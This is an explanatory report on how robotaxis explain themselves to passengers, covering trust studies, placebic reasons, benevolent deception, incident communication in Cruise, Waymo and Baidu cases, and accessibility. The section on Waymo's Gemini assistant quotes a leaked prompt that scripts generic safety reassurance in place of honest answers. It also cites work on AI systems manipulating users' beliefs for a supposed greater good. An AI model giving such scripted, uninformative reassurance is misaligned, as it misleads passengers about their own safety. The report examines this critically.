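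Wang and colleagues studied 30 first-time riders, who had to say what they were thinking throughout a 40-minute trip, could not use their phones and rated their trust every two minutes. An ordinary passenger probably pays less attention than these riders did, but more than Xie's. Trust fluctuated in 16 of Wang's riders, rose in 11, stayed constant in two and fell in one.

When riders explained these changes, they mostly talked about the driving. Smooth, cautious driving raised trust, while confusing lane changes lowered it. All 30 riders commented on how the car drove, making 143 comments in total, while 16 riders made 36 comments about the screen. More than half of the screen comments were negative, including complaints about delayed updates and missing traffic information. The screen did help some riders. One was impressed when it showed a small motorcycle, and later started looking at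 it again as the traffic got more complicated.

Explaining the car's behavior might have helped with some of the driving that riders disliked. One rider called the car "stupid" for waiting behind a stopped vehicle instead of changing lanes. If the car had detected a motorcycle coming up in the next lane, telling the rider so would have corrected the mistake. But if the car was too cautious, an honest explanation would have confirmed the complaint. Operators should therefore not expect explanations always to raise trust, and should be suspicious of any that raise it regardless of how the car drove.

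Deng and He also cite a field study by Gu and colleagues, in which detailed written explanations helped keep robotaxi passengers' sense of safety steady during incidents. This fits Xie's finding, since an explanation can do little for a passenger when nothing puzzling happens.

### From the first ride to the hundredth

Thirteen of Wang's 30 riders were curious about the technology. They asked, for example, how the car recognises traffic signals or which method it uses to navigate, and one wanted the screen to explain such details. This curiosity may reflect a lasting need or the novelty of a first ride.

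Research on real rides has concentrated on newcomers. Xie and Wang both recruited people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, and *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) also investigates how trust changes over a first trip. This focus makes sense because most people's next ride would be their first. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that more than nine in ten American adults have never ridden in one. But regular customers presumably take a large share of all rides, and a display that suits a newcomer could annoy people who see it every day.

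Deng and He recorded how many rides each of their 18 interviewees had taken, so their interviews offer some evidence about experienced riders. The table shows what five of the 18 said about explanations and how many rides each had taken.

| Rides taken | What the rider said about explanations |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Wanted the car to announce routine actions such as lane changes and acceleration |
| 10–20 | Wanted to know what was happening when something seemed abnormal or a stop lasted too long |
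| 20–30 | Wanted a reason for sudden hard braking |
| 67 | Complained that the car always used the same sentence about complex traffic |
| More than 100 | Wanted a reason for sudden stops, and the option of changing the route |

The person who wanted routine announcements had hardly ridden, while the most experienced riders still wanted reasons for unusual events. The rider with more than 100 trips had at first worried that the car might run out of power or lose its signal, but said these worries faded because neither had happened. Five people are far too few to establish a pattern, and those who disliked the service may have stopped using it before anyone could interview them. But the pattern is plausible, because riders learn from experience what the car normally does and so need less commentary on it. They learn much less about rare events, and a sudden stop may be more surprising after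 100 smooth rides than on the first ride.

Deng and He conclude that more explanation is not always better, and that passengers should be able to choose when they get explanations and in what form. Essential information in an emergency should not depend on these settings. This seems right, but many people never change a setting, so the default matters more than the range of options. A reasonable default would be a fuller introduction on the first ride or two, then a short reason after hard braking or a long stop, with everything else available on request. The reason should be specific to the event, because a regular rider learns nothing from a stock phrase that appears at every stop.

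An operator could test this by following the same customers for their first 20 rides. It could let them turn the commentary on or off, and record how often they look at the screen or ask why the car has stopped. It should also check whether they understood the explanations, because trust ratings would not measure that.

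## Reassurance and information

A stock phrase on a robotaxi's screen may reassure a passenger even if it explains nothing, but reassurance can also be informative. For example, a support worker who has looked through the car's cameras can calm a passenger by telling her that the road ahead is clear. One way to judge whether a reassuring message is informative is to ask how often the passenger would have received it if something had been wrong.

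### A test for information

A message informs someone about a system only if it is more likely in one state of the system than in another. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the message in one state divided by its probability in the other. Take a robotaxi that has stopped, and call the stop "confused" if the software cannot work out what to do and "normal" otherwise. Bayes' rule gives:

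Odds of confusion after the message = odds before × P(message | confused) ÷ P(message | normal)

Suppose 1% of stops are confused, so the odds of confusion are 1 to 99. If "all is well" appears at every stop, the ratio is 1 and the chance of confusion stays at 1%. If it appears at 95% of normal stops and 20% of confused ones, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and seeing it lowers the chance of confusion to about 0.2%. The table shows the results over 10,000 stops.

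| What the passenger sees | Normal stops | Confused stops | Chance that the car is confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All is well" | 9,405 | 20 | 0.2% |
| No message | 495 | 80 | 14% |
| Either | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |

A passenger who knows how the message works has good reason to worry when it doesn't appear. Her estimate of the risk still averages 1% over all stops. The message makes her worry more at the stops where the risk is higher and less at the others, without reducing the total, so an operator cannot make well-informed passengers calmer at every stop by telling them more.

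A reassuring notice can calm people who overestimate the risk. A nervous newcomer may think the car is confused at one stop in five, and a notice giving the true figure of one in a hundred would correct her. The notice would be honest even if the car showed it at every stop, because it describes the service as a whole. But it would not help her tell whether the car is confused at this stop. Anyone testing whether a message is informative therefore has to say which situations it should distinguish.

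Passengers don't know the real probabilities, so they have to act on the ones they assume. If the car shows "all is well" at every stop but a passenger assumes it does so selectively, as in the table, she will put the chance of confusion at 0.2% when it is really 1%, and be calmer than the risk warrants. The operator could work out the true ratio from its own records, but she can't.

### Do empty reasons work?

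The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons is an experiment described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached each of 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, and some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". Others heard "because I have to make copies", which the paper calls *placebic* because it has the form of a reason but no content.

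| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (the experimenter had fewer pages to copy) | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large (the experimenter had more pages to copy) | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

Popular accounts tend to repeat the first row and leave out the second. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, shows that the data can support little. Only 15 people were in each of the first two groups for small favours, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. With both sizes of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11.

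Gelman searched for replications and found only a partial one. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also approached people at copiers, but gave different reasons. People agreed less often when the reason was within the asker's control ("I don't want to wait") than when it wasn't ("I feel really sick"), which suggests that they were listening to the content. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

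Even if the experiment's findings are right, they give operators little reason to rely on uninformative messages, because the uninformative reason worked only when little was at stake. A passenger who has lost a minute at a crossing might accept "stopped for traffic reasons", but she will probably want to know more if her car has stopped across a tram line.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether placebic explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a diet app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad,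 while four people in each of the other groups did. Both groups that got explanations also gave higher ratings on nearly all the questions about trust.

With ten people in each group, a difference of zero versus four would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic version also promised that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the empty reason. A fairer comparison would have given the first group the same promise with no reason.

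*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, reports an experiment that points the other way. People judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help. Some also saw a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. But most people have opinions about songs, while a passenger in the back seat often cannot see why the car has stopped, so she has less to check a bogus explanation against.

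The evidence that empty reasons soothe people is therefore thin, but it is enough to justify Eiband's suggestion that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. If riders feel safer with "yielding to a cyclist" than with a blank screen, the experimenters should also try "stopping because the car needs to stop". If riders feel just as safe with that message, they were not responding to the information in the first one.

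### Benevolent deception

A designer might admit that a message is empty, or even false, and still defend it because it helps the recipient. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, use the term *benevolent deception* for deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They object that designers have treated all deception as taboo and so have never worked out when it is acceptable.

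Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of the hundreds of examples of deception that Adar has collected. In the 1960s, electronic telephone exchanges sometimes misrouted a call. Engineers let it go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again. Amusement parks have posted signs that overestimate the wait. Researchers have tested rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, to get her past a limit she has learned to expect.

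The telephone case is fairly harmless because the caller would have hung up and redialled even if she had known the truth. The patient has chosen recovery as her goal, and the robot's false reading serves it. A robotaxi passenger who is falsely told that all is well is worse off than either of them, because the truth might lead her to fasten her seat belt, ring support or get out while the car is standing still.

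Adar also collected examples of buttons that do nothing, which are common in lifts and at pedestrian crossings. A dummy "close door" button does little harm because the doors close by themselves, but a dummy "pull over" button in a robotaxi could be dangerous. The likelihood test applies here with the roles reversed, so a "pull over" button is real only if the car is more likely to pull over when someone presses it than when nobody does.

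A soothing falsehood that calms a passenger in a stalled car makes her feel better and also reduces calls and complaints to the operator, so asking who benefits does not settle whether it is benevolent. Monahan (2016) raises a political worry in *Built to lie*, arguing that devices such as untrustworthy thermostats in hotels and workplaces are part of the normal order of technology, not exceptions to it. An office worker with a dummy thermostat has no say over the temperature, but may never ask for one because she thinks she already has it. Reassurance could likewise make people's lack of control easier to bear and so less likely to change.

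People also seem to resent lies that rely on the liar's guess about what is best for them. *Paternalistic lies* reports seven studies with 2,260 participants, who reacted badly to such lies even if they got the outcome they preferred, though they appreciated lies that clearly left them better off. They doubted the liars' good intentions, felt that the lie violated their autonomy and thought the liars had misjudged what they wanted. Explaining the good intentions only partly helped. False reassurance in a robotaxi would usually be a lie of this kind, since some passengers would much rather know the truth.

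### What calm is worth

Fear is unpleasant, and it is useless to someone who can do nothing about its cause. It can also be dangerous, for example if a frightened passenger climbs out into moving traffic. It may be kind for an operator to soothe her, and requiring every reassurance to include information would be too strict.

False reassurance can take away a passenger's chance to protect herself. With a few seconds' warning she could put down a hot drink and sit back in her seat, and with a few minutes' warning she could call someone or leave. The same is true outside traffic. If a benefits office's website shows "your claim is progressing" whether an official is working on the file or has lost it, a reassured claimant may miss the deadline to appeal.

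In the table of 10,000 stops, the selective message already calms passengers at 9,425. Showing it at the other 575 as well would spare passengers some needless worry at 495 stops and mislead them at 80, about one in seven, where the car really is confused. If a warning would make a real difference at one in a hundred confused stops, showing the message at every stop would do harm at just under one stop in 10,000. That is a bad trade if the harm is a serious injury, but possibly a reasonable one if it is a missed appointment.

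But this assumes that passengers keep believing the message. Suppose the operator still shows it at 95% of normal stops and, to avoid alarming anyone, also shows it at every confused one. The message is then 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely at a confused stop as at a normal one, so "all is well" is very slightly bad news. Passengers who find this out have no reason to feel calmer when they see the message, even at the 9,405 normal stops where it is true.

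There may still be cases where a passenger can do nothing and a falsehood would spare her some fear, but the operator will seldom know when it is facing one. For example, it may not know that she has taken off her seat belt to reach a bag, or that she would want to call her family.

### What the screen draws

Waymo's passenger screen gives riders both reassurance and information, sometimes in the same picture. In the Institute of Design talk *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025), Powell explains that early riders were anxious around construction zones, which can appear within hours. Waymo started drawing the traffic cones its cars had detected. Riders still mention this in the company's research, and Powell thinks few features have brought as much benefit for the effort.

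Riders also asked why the screen showed no buildings, so Waymo added them, using shapes from Google Maps. Powell calls them a soft reference to the real world, and the designers dimmed them so that traffic and pedestrians would stand out.

The cones pass the test for perception because a cone that the sensors missed would not be on the screen. The buildings come from the map and would appear even if the sensors had failed, so they do not pass. They may help a rider get her bearings, but they are not evidence that the car is detecting its surroundings. Riders can easily read too much into the cones as well. A car can draw every cone in the right place and still wrongly identify which lane they close, as the robotaxi that stopped short of the crossing did.

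Designers can tell the two kinds apart by asking of each item on the screen whether it would disappear if the sensors stopped working.

### The Gemini assistant in Waymo's cars

Since August 2026, passengers in Waymo's Ojai vans, which were designed for ride-hailing, have also been able to ask an AI assistant questions aloud. The vans are open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The assistant runs on Google's Gemini model and stays inactive until a passenger presses its icon.

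Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the assistant as independent of the Waymo Driver, the company's automated driving system. The assistant can change the temperature, answer general questions and pass on a request to pull over. It cannot otherwise control the car's movement or route, and it has no access to real-time driving data. Alvarez's *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (2026) reports that it can give trip information such as the destination and arrival time.

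The assistant therefore has no data on what the car has detected, how close the next lorry is or why the car braked. If a passenger asks "Was that too close?", the range of possible replies is the same after a safe pass as after a near miss, so the reply is no evidence of which one happened (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). A better language model would not change this. The arrival time is a partial exception, because a long hold-up should push it back.

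Neither Waymo's announcement nor Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) explains how the assistant answers questions about driving. The nearest evidence comes from an unreleased version. Jane Manchun Wong found its system prompt, which was more than 1,200 lines long, in the code of Waymo's app and published it in late 2025 in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*.

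If a passenger questioned what the car was doing, the assistant was never to explain, confirm, deny or comment on it. It was to say that it could not analyse specific driving events, then immediately make a general statement about safety. A separate "reassurance protocol" covered nervous passengers. If a passenger said "That seems close", the assistant was to acknowledge the feeling and then describe the car as "designed to maintain a safe distance from everything it sees".

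Waymo may have dropped these instructions before the release. It changed at least one related feature. The earlier version could only direct passengers to the "pull over" button, but the released version can pass on their request to pull over. A company spokesperson said at the time that some of the features might never reach riders.

The passenger's remark is better evidence than the scripted reply. Suppose one pass in 1,000 is too close, and passengers comment on 30% of those passes and 1% of the others. Her remark then raises the chance that this pass was too close from 0.1% to about 3%. Because the reply is scripted, it gives her no reason to revise that figure. If she concludes from it that there was nothing to worry about, her judgment is less accurate than it was before the reply.

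The ban on explaining is easy to defend, because a language model with no driving data would have to invent a reason for a swerve, and a passenger could not tell an invented reason from a true one. The general statement about safety is harder to defend, because she asked about one lorry and the answer describes how Waymo designed its cars. The assistant would be more honest if it told her that it has no data on how the car is driving, pointed her to the map on the screen and offered to call support. The unreleased version already had a function for this call. Waymo could also give the assistant the short status line shown on the screen, such as "yielding to cyclist", so that its reply reflected what the car was doing.

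An operator could manipulate people without intending to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, point out that an AI system that models people's beliefs could manipulate them for some greater good, even if nobody is malicious and its goals contain no error. For example, a company might adjust its assistant according to how calm riders say they felt. These adjustments would favor soothing replies whether or not the driving was safe.

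### When reassurance is permissible

An operator is free to use soft lighting, music and a gentle voice, because they make no claim about the car and so cannot be false. The Ojai's Calm Mode dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information. This also seems fine as long as urgent messages still get through, because the passenger chooses it and it tells her nothing untrue.

When reassurance makes a claim, the claim must be true in the sense the passenger will take it, and the operator must be set up to send her something else if it is not. "A support worker has checked the road, and we'll move in a minute" meets both conditions if a worker really has checked. A fleet's safety record can be true and still fail the first condition when it is given in answer to a question about one lorry. Nobody would mistake it for such an answer if it appeared in the app before the ride. Reassurance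 should not make it harder to find the stop button or reach support, whether or not it makes a claim.

Taxi drivers often tell passengers not to worry, and nobody accuses them of deception. A driver who says this has usually looked at the road, and would probably say something else, or sound different, if a lorry were about to hit the car, so his words depend on what he has seen. A passenger may hear the same words from an assistant in the same way, even if the assistant has no view of the road.

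Another objection is that the car may not detect its own confusion. The test allows for this, and the example already assumes that the message wrongly appears at 20% of confused stops. But the operator has to measure the rate. If "all is well" appears at 90% of confused stops, the ratio is 0.95 and the message is almost uninformative, even if the company is sincere.

The hardest objection concerns the stops with no message. If silence means a 14% chance that the car is confused, some passengers may panic, and a few may get out when they would be safer inside. The operator could avoid both silence and falsehood by showing "The car is working out what is ahead. Please keep your seat belt on", which is true at those stops and gives the passenger something sensible to do. She may still be more worried than she would be with "all is well", and at 495 of the 575 stops her worry will be needless.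 That is a real drawback, and passengers who want to avoid it can reasonably ask for fewer messages. An operator that decides for them is guessing what they want, which participants in *Paternalistic lies* objected to.

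## When the vehicle stalls, errs or crashes

A car can tell its passenger that it is "working out what is ahead" only if its software has detected that it cannot interpret the scene. People need such messages most when something has gone wrong, which is also when the sensors, software and phone connection behind them are most likely to have failed. Four incidents between 2023 and 2026 show what passengers, bystanders and rescuers could find out in such cases.

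### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, and the Cruise car hit her too. Cruise (2024) later sent California's utilities regulator an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent thought that both the car and a human driver would probably have had too little time to avoid her. But an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

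| Seconds after the car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 30 km/h, and the software recorded a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel ran over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.8 | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again |
| 3.8 | Traction control came on because her body was resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggered an immediate stop |
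| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The software lost track of the woman's position just before the impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't recognise this because of a labelling mistake in its map.

The woman was underneath the car, so no signal from it could have helped her, but a signal to it might have. Her lower legs were in view of its left-hand camera throughout, so a passer-by on that side could probably have seen them too. Shouting can stop a human driver, but this car had no driver to hear it. An outside stop button would let bystanders intervene, though it would also let a stranger hold a passenger's car in place. Remote staff could not help in time either. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw and heard the impact,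 and another saw the car already pulling over.

The first public accounts were misleading. The fire department announced that rescuers had found a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle, but did not mention the Nissan. Cruise was eager to correct the impression that its car had caused the accident, and its staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They did not yet know this was false. By the next morning more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging, but the company never told the media. It tried to show regulators the full video without pointing out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators, but it worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

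An accurate account matters even to people who could do nothing at the time. An injured pedestrian may need it to claim compensation, and residents need it to judge whether the cars should be on their streets.

### Eight circles in a car park

In December 2024, a Waymo taking the entrepreneur Mike Johns to the airport in Phoenix circled a car park eight times, according to WTAM's *Passenger Got Trapped In Driverless Cab As It Endlessly Drove In Circles* (2025). In January, news outlets covered his video of the ride.

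A support agent spoke to Johns through the car's speakers. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* describes a recording in which the agent tells him that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue". Johns asked whether someone had hacked it. Fortune's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025) reports that the agent could do little to stop the circling and avoided specific questions, so Johns suspected he was talking to a bot. Waymo said its support agents are all human, according to Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy*.

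The delay was only five minutes and Johns caught his flight. The incident could have ended worse, because he says in ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) that he wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop. "Routing issue" was probably accurate, but it didn't help him decide what to do. An instruction to press "pull over" and stay out of the front seat would have helped him more. It is unclear whether he tried the button.

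### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Futurism's *Waymo Problems* describes at least five stuck in one intersection, and drivers honking in vain at a stationary car.

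The hazard lights showed that something was wrong, which was already obvious, but not whether the cars would move. Gizmodo traces the stops to the system through which the cars request feedback, so a car could presumably have set off at any moment, as soon as it received a reply. A driver waiting behind it had no way to know whether that would take ten seconds or an hour.

Transport Topics reports that one passenger, Riva, tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, gave up because other riders' calls had overwhelmed the service, and walked the last couple of blocks. He lost little by getting out, since he was on a city street and close to his destination.

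### More than a hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Passengers in Wuhan, China, faced a harder choice on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at around 9 p.m., some of them in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides. Tech Brew (2026) notes that robotaxis are generally designed to pull over when something goes wrong, but these stopped where they were. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops. There were minor collisions, but police said nobody was hurt.

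One passenger's screen read "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes", but nobody came, according to the Associated Press (2026). The passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out. Others were too frightened to leave. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a man named Lu says he was stuck for nearly two hours while lorries sped past. His calls to the number on the rear-seat screen kept getting cut off. Another rider wrote on the social media platform Rednote, according to Information Age, that every agent claimed to have sent a specialist. After 10:30 p.m. the service cancelled the order while the rider was still on an overpass.

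Five minutes may be a sensible estimate of the wait for help when one car breaks down, but it is far too short when a hundred do. Passengers can work out from the wait that many cars have failed, but only slowly. Suppose a rider at first thinks there is a 5% chance that the whole fleet has failed. Help takes five minutes on average for a single breakdown and 90 minutes for a fleet-wide failure, and in each case the chance that it arrives in the next minute is the same however long she has waited. After 15 minutes without help, the chance of a fleet-wide failure has risen to 47%, and after 30 minutes to 94%. The operator could tell her at the start, because it can see how many of its cars have stopped.

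Staying in the car was not clearly safe either. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. A passenger in the fast lane therefore had to compare two dangers with very little information about either.

### What each person has to decide

The cases suggest working backwards from people's decisions to the information they need.

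| Person | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether to stay inside, get out or call someone else | Whether it is safe to get out, who has been contacted and how long help will take |
| Bystander | Whether to wait, go around the car or cross in front of it | Whether the car may move again |
| Emergency responder | How to approach the car and whether to search it | Whether the car is disabled and whether anyone is inside |

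How safely a passenger can get out depends mainly on the road. A support worker can judge this through the car's cameras. Without a connection, the car may still be able to use its stored map to give different advice at a kerb than in the middle of an expressway.

A passenger also needs to know whether anyone has accepted responsibility for helping her. "Request sent at 21:04, nobody assigned yet" would have been more useful in Wuhan than a promise of help in five minutes, because it describes only what has already happened and stays true however long the queue is. Some passengers might be alarmed and step into traffic, so advice about getting out should appear on the same screen. But a false estimate only postpones the alarm, and a passenger who believes it may delay calling the police.

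A bystander can safely walk in front of a car that cannot move, but not one that is waiting for a reply from remote staff. Hazard lights look the same in both cases. Drivers have a similar problem. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos before calling the police. If the cars had shown that they were disabled, she might have looked for a way around them much earlier. Such a signal must be reliable, since people in simulators have walked out in front of cars whose lights wrongly showed that they were yielding.

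Responders often have to act before they know whether there is an emergency. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. When Los Angeles firefighters woke Ditto Kasendar, his six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour earlier. Remote staff had tried to wake him through the car's speakers. Such staff can also see inside the car through cameras, so they should tell the emergency dispatcher not only that somebody isn't answering, but also how many people they can see and whether anyone is moving.

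A firefighter reaching under a car needs to be able to disable it or check that someone else has, not just receive a message that it is disabled. Unlike a passer-by, she is trained and has authority at the scene, so operators can reasonably give her some control over the car.

### What Waymo promises

Less than six weeks after the San Francisco power failure, Waymo submitted an updated Passenger Safety Plan to California's regulator. The plan, attached to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), describes what the company intends to do when a trip goes wrong.

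Waymo passengers can call support from the screen or the app, and agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. If the car's software detects a possible collision or another interruption, it alerts Waymo's staff, who check on the passengers and call 911 if anyone needs medical help. Staff can also order a replacement car. The screen gives instructions when a trip is interrupted, and an alert warns passengers if they open the door when a cyclist or another road user is approaching.

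Staff can play recorded messages to people outside through the car's speakers, such as "I'm planning to move but need more space" and "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way." These nearly answer the bystander's question and are far more informative than hazard lights.

Responders can talk to staff through the car's speakers or scan a QR code on the window to reach a hotline. Staff can authorise police to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away. In very limited circumstances, staff can move the car remotely, at very low speed and over a very short distance, such as from a freeway lane to the shoulder. Waymo says it has trained more than 11,500 of California's first responders.

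These arrangements suit a single car in trouble much better than a stalled fleet. If 20 agents each spend five minutes per call, they can handle four calls a minute, so when 400 stranded riders ring at once, the last will wait 95 minutes. A replacement car doesn't help if it has stopped too. An operator can avoid much of the queue by sending the same message to every affected screen, without using agents' time. Waymo says it is exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers, and it adjusts its support staff as ridership grows, but the plan includes no target for answering calls when many cars fail together.

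The outside messages also have a weakness, because the car can play some of them without a worker's involvement. If "help is on the way" is one of these, people can trust it only if the software waits to play it until someone has accepted the job. Otherwise it would fail the test for empty messages, as the five-minute estimate in Wuhan did.

Bystanders get the least support. The plan gives non-riders a contact form on Waymo's website and promises an initial reply within 24 hours, which would not have helped the woman behind the two cars. A phone number on the outside of the car that anyone could call would serve her better, though the operator would have to handle prank calls.

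Responders may also lose their link to the company in an emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power failure knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. A union leader quoted by Fortune (2025) raised a similar concern, which is reasonable even though his union represents drivers and so has an interest in slowing the technology. If police need an agent's permission to move a car, they cannot get that permission when the network fails. Operators should give trained responders a way to immobilise and move a car that works without a connection.

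### Failures the software does not detect

The cars in Wuhan could display a fault. The Cruise car could not have displayed "I am dragging someone", because its software had recorded a side impact and was carrying out the manoeuvre for that kind of collision. The signal depends on the same mistaken record as the driving, so better wording or a brighter lamp would not help.

An *independent monitor*, a separate check that uses different evidence from the driving software, can help. The Cruise car had something like one. A mismatch in wheel speeds made it stop even though its perception system had not identified the woman underneath, but only after it had been moving for about four seconds. An impact followed immediately by activation of the anti-lock brakes was an earlier warning, and a monitor that treated this combination as a reason not to move might have prevented the dragging.

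A monitor for Johns's car could have been simpler. If the car moves for two minutes without getting closer to its destination, something is probably wrong, even if each turn is safe. The screen could then show the passenger how to stop the ride, even before the cause is known.

A monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same failures as the driving software. Suppose the software misses one failure in 100 and the monitor misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same failure one time in 1,000. But if shared sensors hide half of the software's missed failures from the monitor too, both miss about one in 180.

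Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly reports a fault on one trip in 10,000, and real faults that the software misses occur on one in 100,000, ten of every eleven reports will be false. At Waymo's half a million rides a week, there would be about 50 false reports a week, and each might leave a car stopped in traffic.

Stopping is therefore not always the safest response. After the San Francisco collision, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software to make them stay put in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). In Wuhan, staying put left passengers in fast traffic. A car that may have hit a person should not move until someone has looked underneath, while one with a fault but no sign of a collision should pull over if it can.

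Cruise's safety system already graded faults in this way. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over. With a more serious one, it would slow gradually and avoid places such as intersections. With a total loss of its main driving system, it would stop in its lane. In all three cases it would then shift into "Park" and turn on its hazard lights, so people outside would see the same signal.

A *default signal* comes on by itself when the driving software stops sending the regular pulse that holds it off. Some railway signals work this way and show "stop" when they lose power. In a robotaxi, a small separate computer could monitor pulses from the driving software and from the support centre. If either set of pulses stopped, the computer could replace the screen's contents with "This car has lost contact with support" and advice on getting out. It should add "and will not move" only if it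 has also locked the drive until a person resets it.

A default signal would not have helped in the Cruise collision, because the software was still running and would have kept sending pulses. Such a signal can detect that a system has gone silent, but an independent monitor is needed to detect that a running system has wrong information about the road.

A stalled car needs electricity to light a lamp or display a message. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. A small reserve battery could power a lamp and a short message for much longer than it could move the car. Operators should also put a printed card inside the car that explains how to open the door by hand, when to stay in the car and which number to ring. Passengers could still read the card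 when the screen is dark, although they couldn't learn from it whether anyone is coming.

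## People whom a visual signal does not reach

A printed card still works when a robotaxi's screen goes dark, but a blind passenger cannot read it. Most signals that researchers have tried on the outside of cars have the same limitation. *Including People with Impairments from the Start* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2019) checked 29 early publications on such signals against principles of universal design, which aim to make products usable by as many people as possible without adaptation. Nineteen relied on sight alone, and none of the 29 met all the criteria.

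| Person | What fails outside the car | What fails inside the car | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Lamps, displays and the sight of the car slowing down | The map and the written reason for a stop | Speech, engine-like sounds, vibration |
| Deaf | Spoken messages and the sound of an approaching car | Voice calls and the voice assistant | Lights, text, symbols |
| Wheelchair user | Displays low on the car, if something blocks the view | Advice to get out, if she needs help to do so | Higher displays, signals on the street |
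| Child | A yielding light that comes on before the car stops | Written instructions, if she cannot read yet | A light that comes on only once the car has stopped |
| Someone who does not read the language | Words such as "STOPPING" | A screen in the wrong language | Symbols, a choice of language |

### Crossing by sound

Sighted pedestrians judge a car mainly by its movement, so they may lose little if its display is dark. A blind pedestrian has to hear the movement. The 2019 review by Colley and colleagues cites research showing that blind people use traffic sounds to decide when to cross, and that blind and sighted people alike locate a quiet hybrid car much later than an ordinary one. *Understanding the Impacts of Connected Autonomous Vehicles on Pedestrians with Visual Impairment* (Soldouz and Habib, 2019) describes a survey in which one comment was "They are too quiet."

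Early braking makes it clearer to sighted people what a car is going to do, but a car also gets quieter as it slows down. Once it has stopped, a blind pedestrian may not be able to tell that it is there. The two people with impaired vision whom the 2019 team interviewed wanted real engine sounds. These would let a blind pedestrian know that a car is there, but not whether it will stay stopped.

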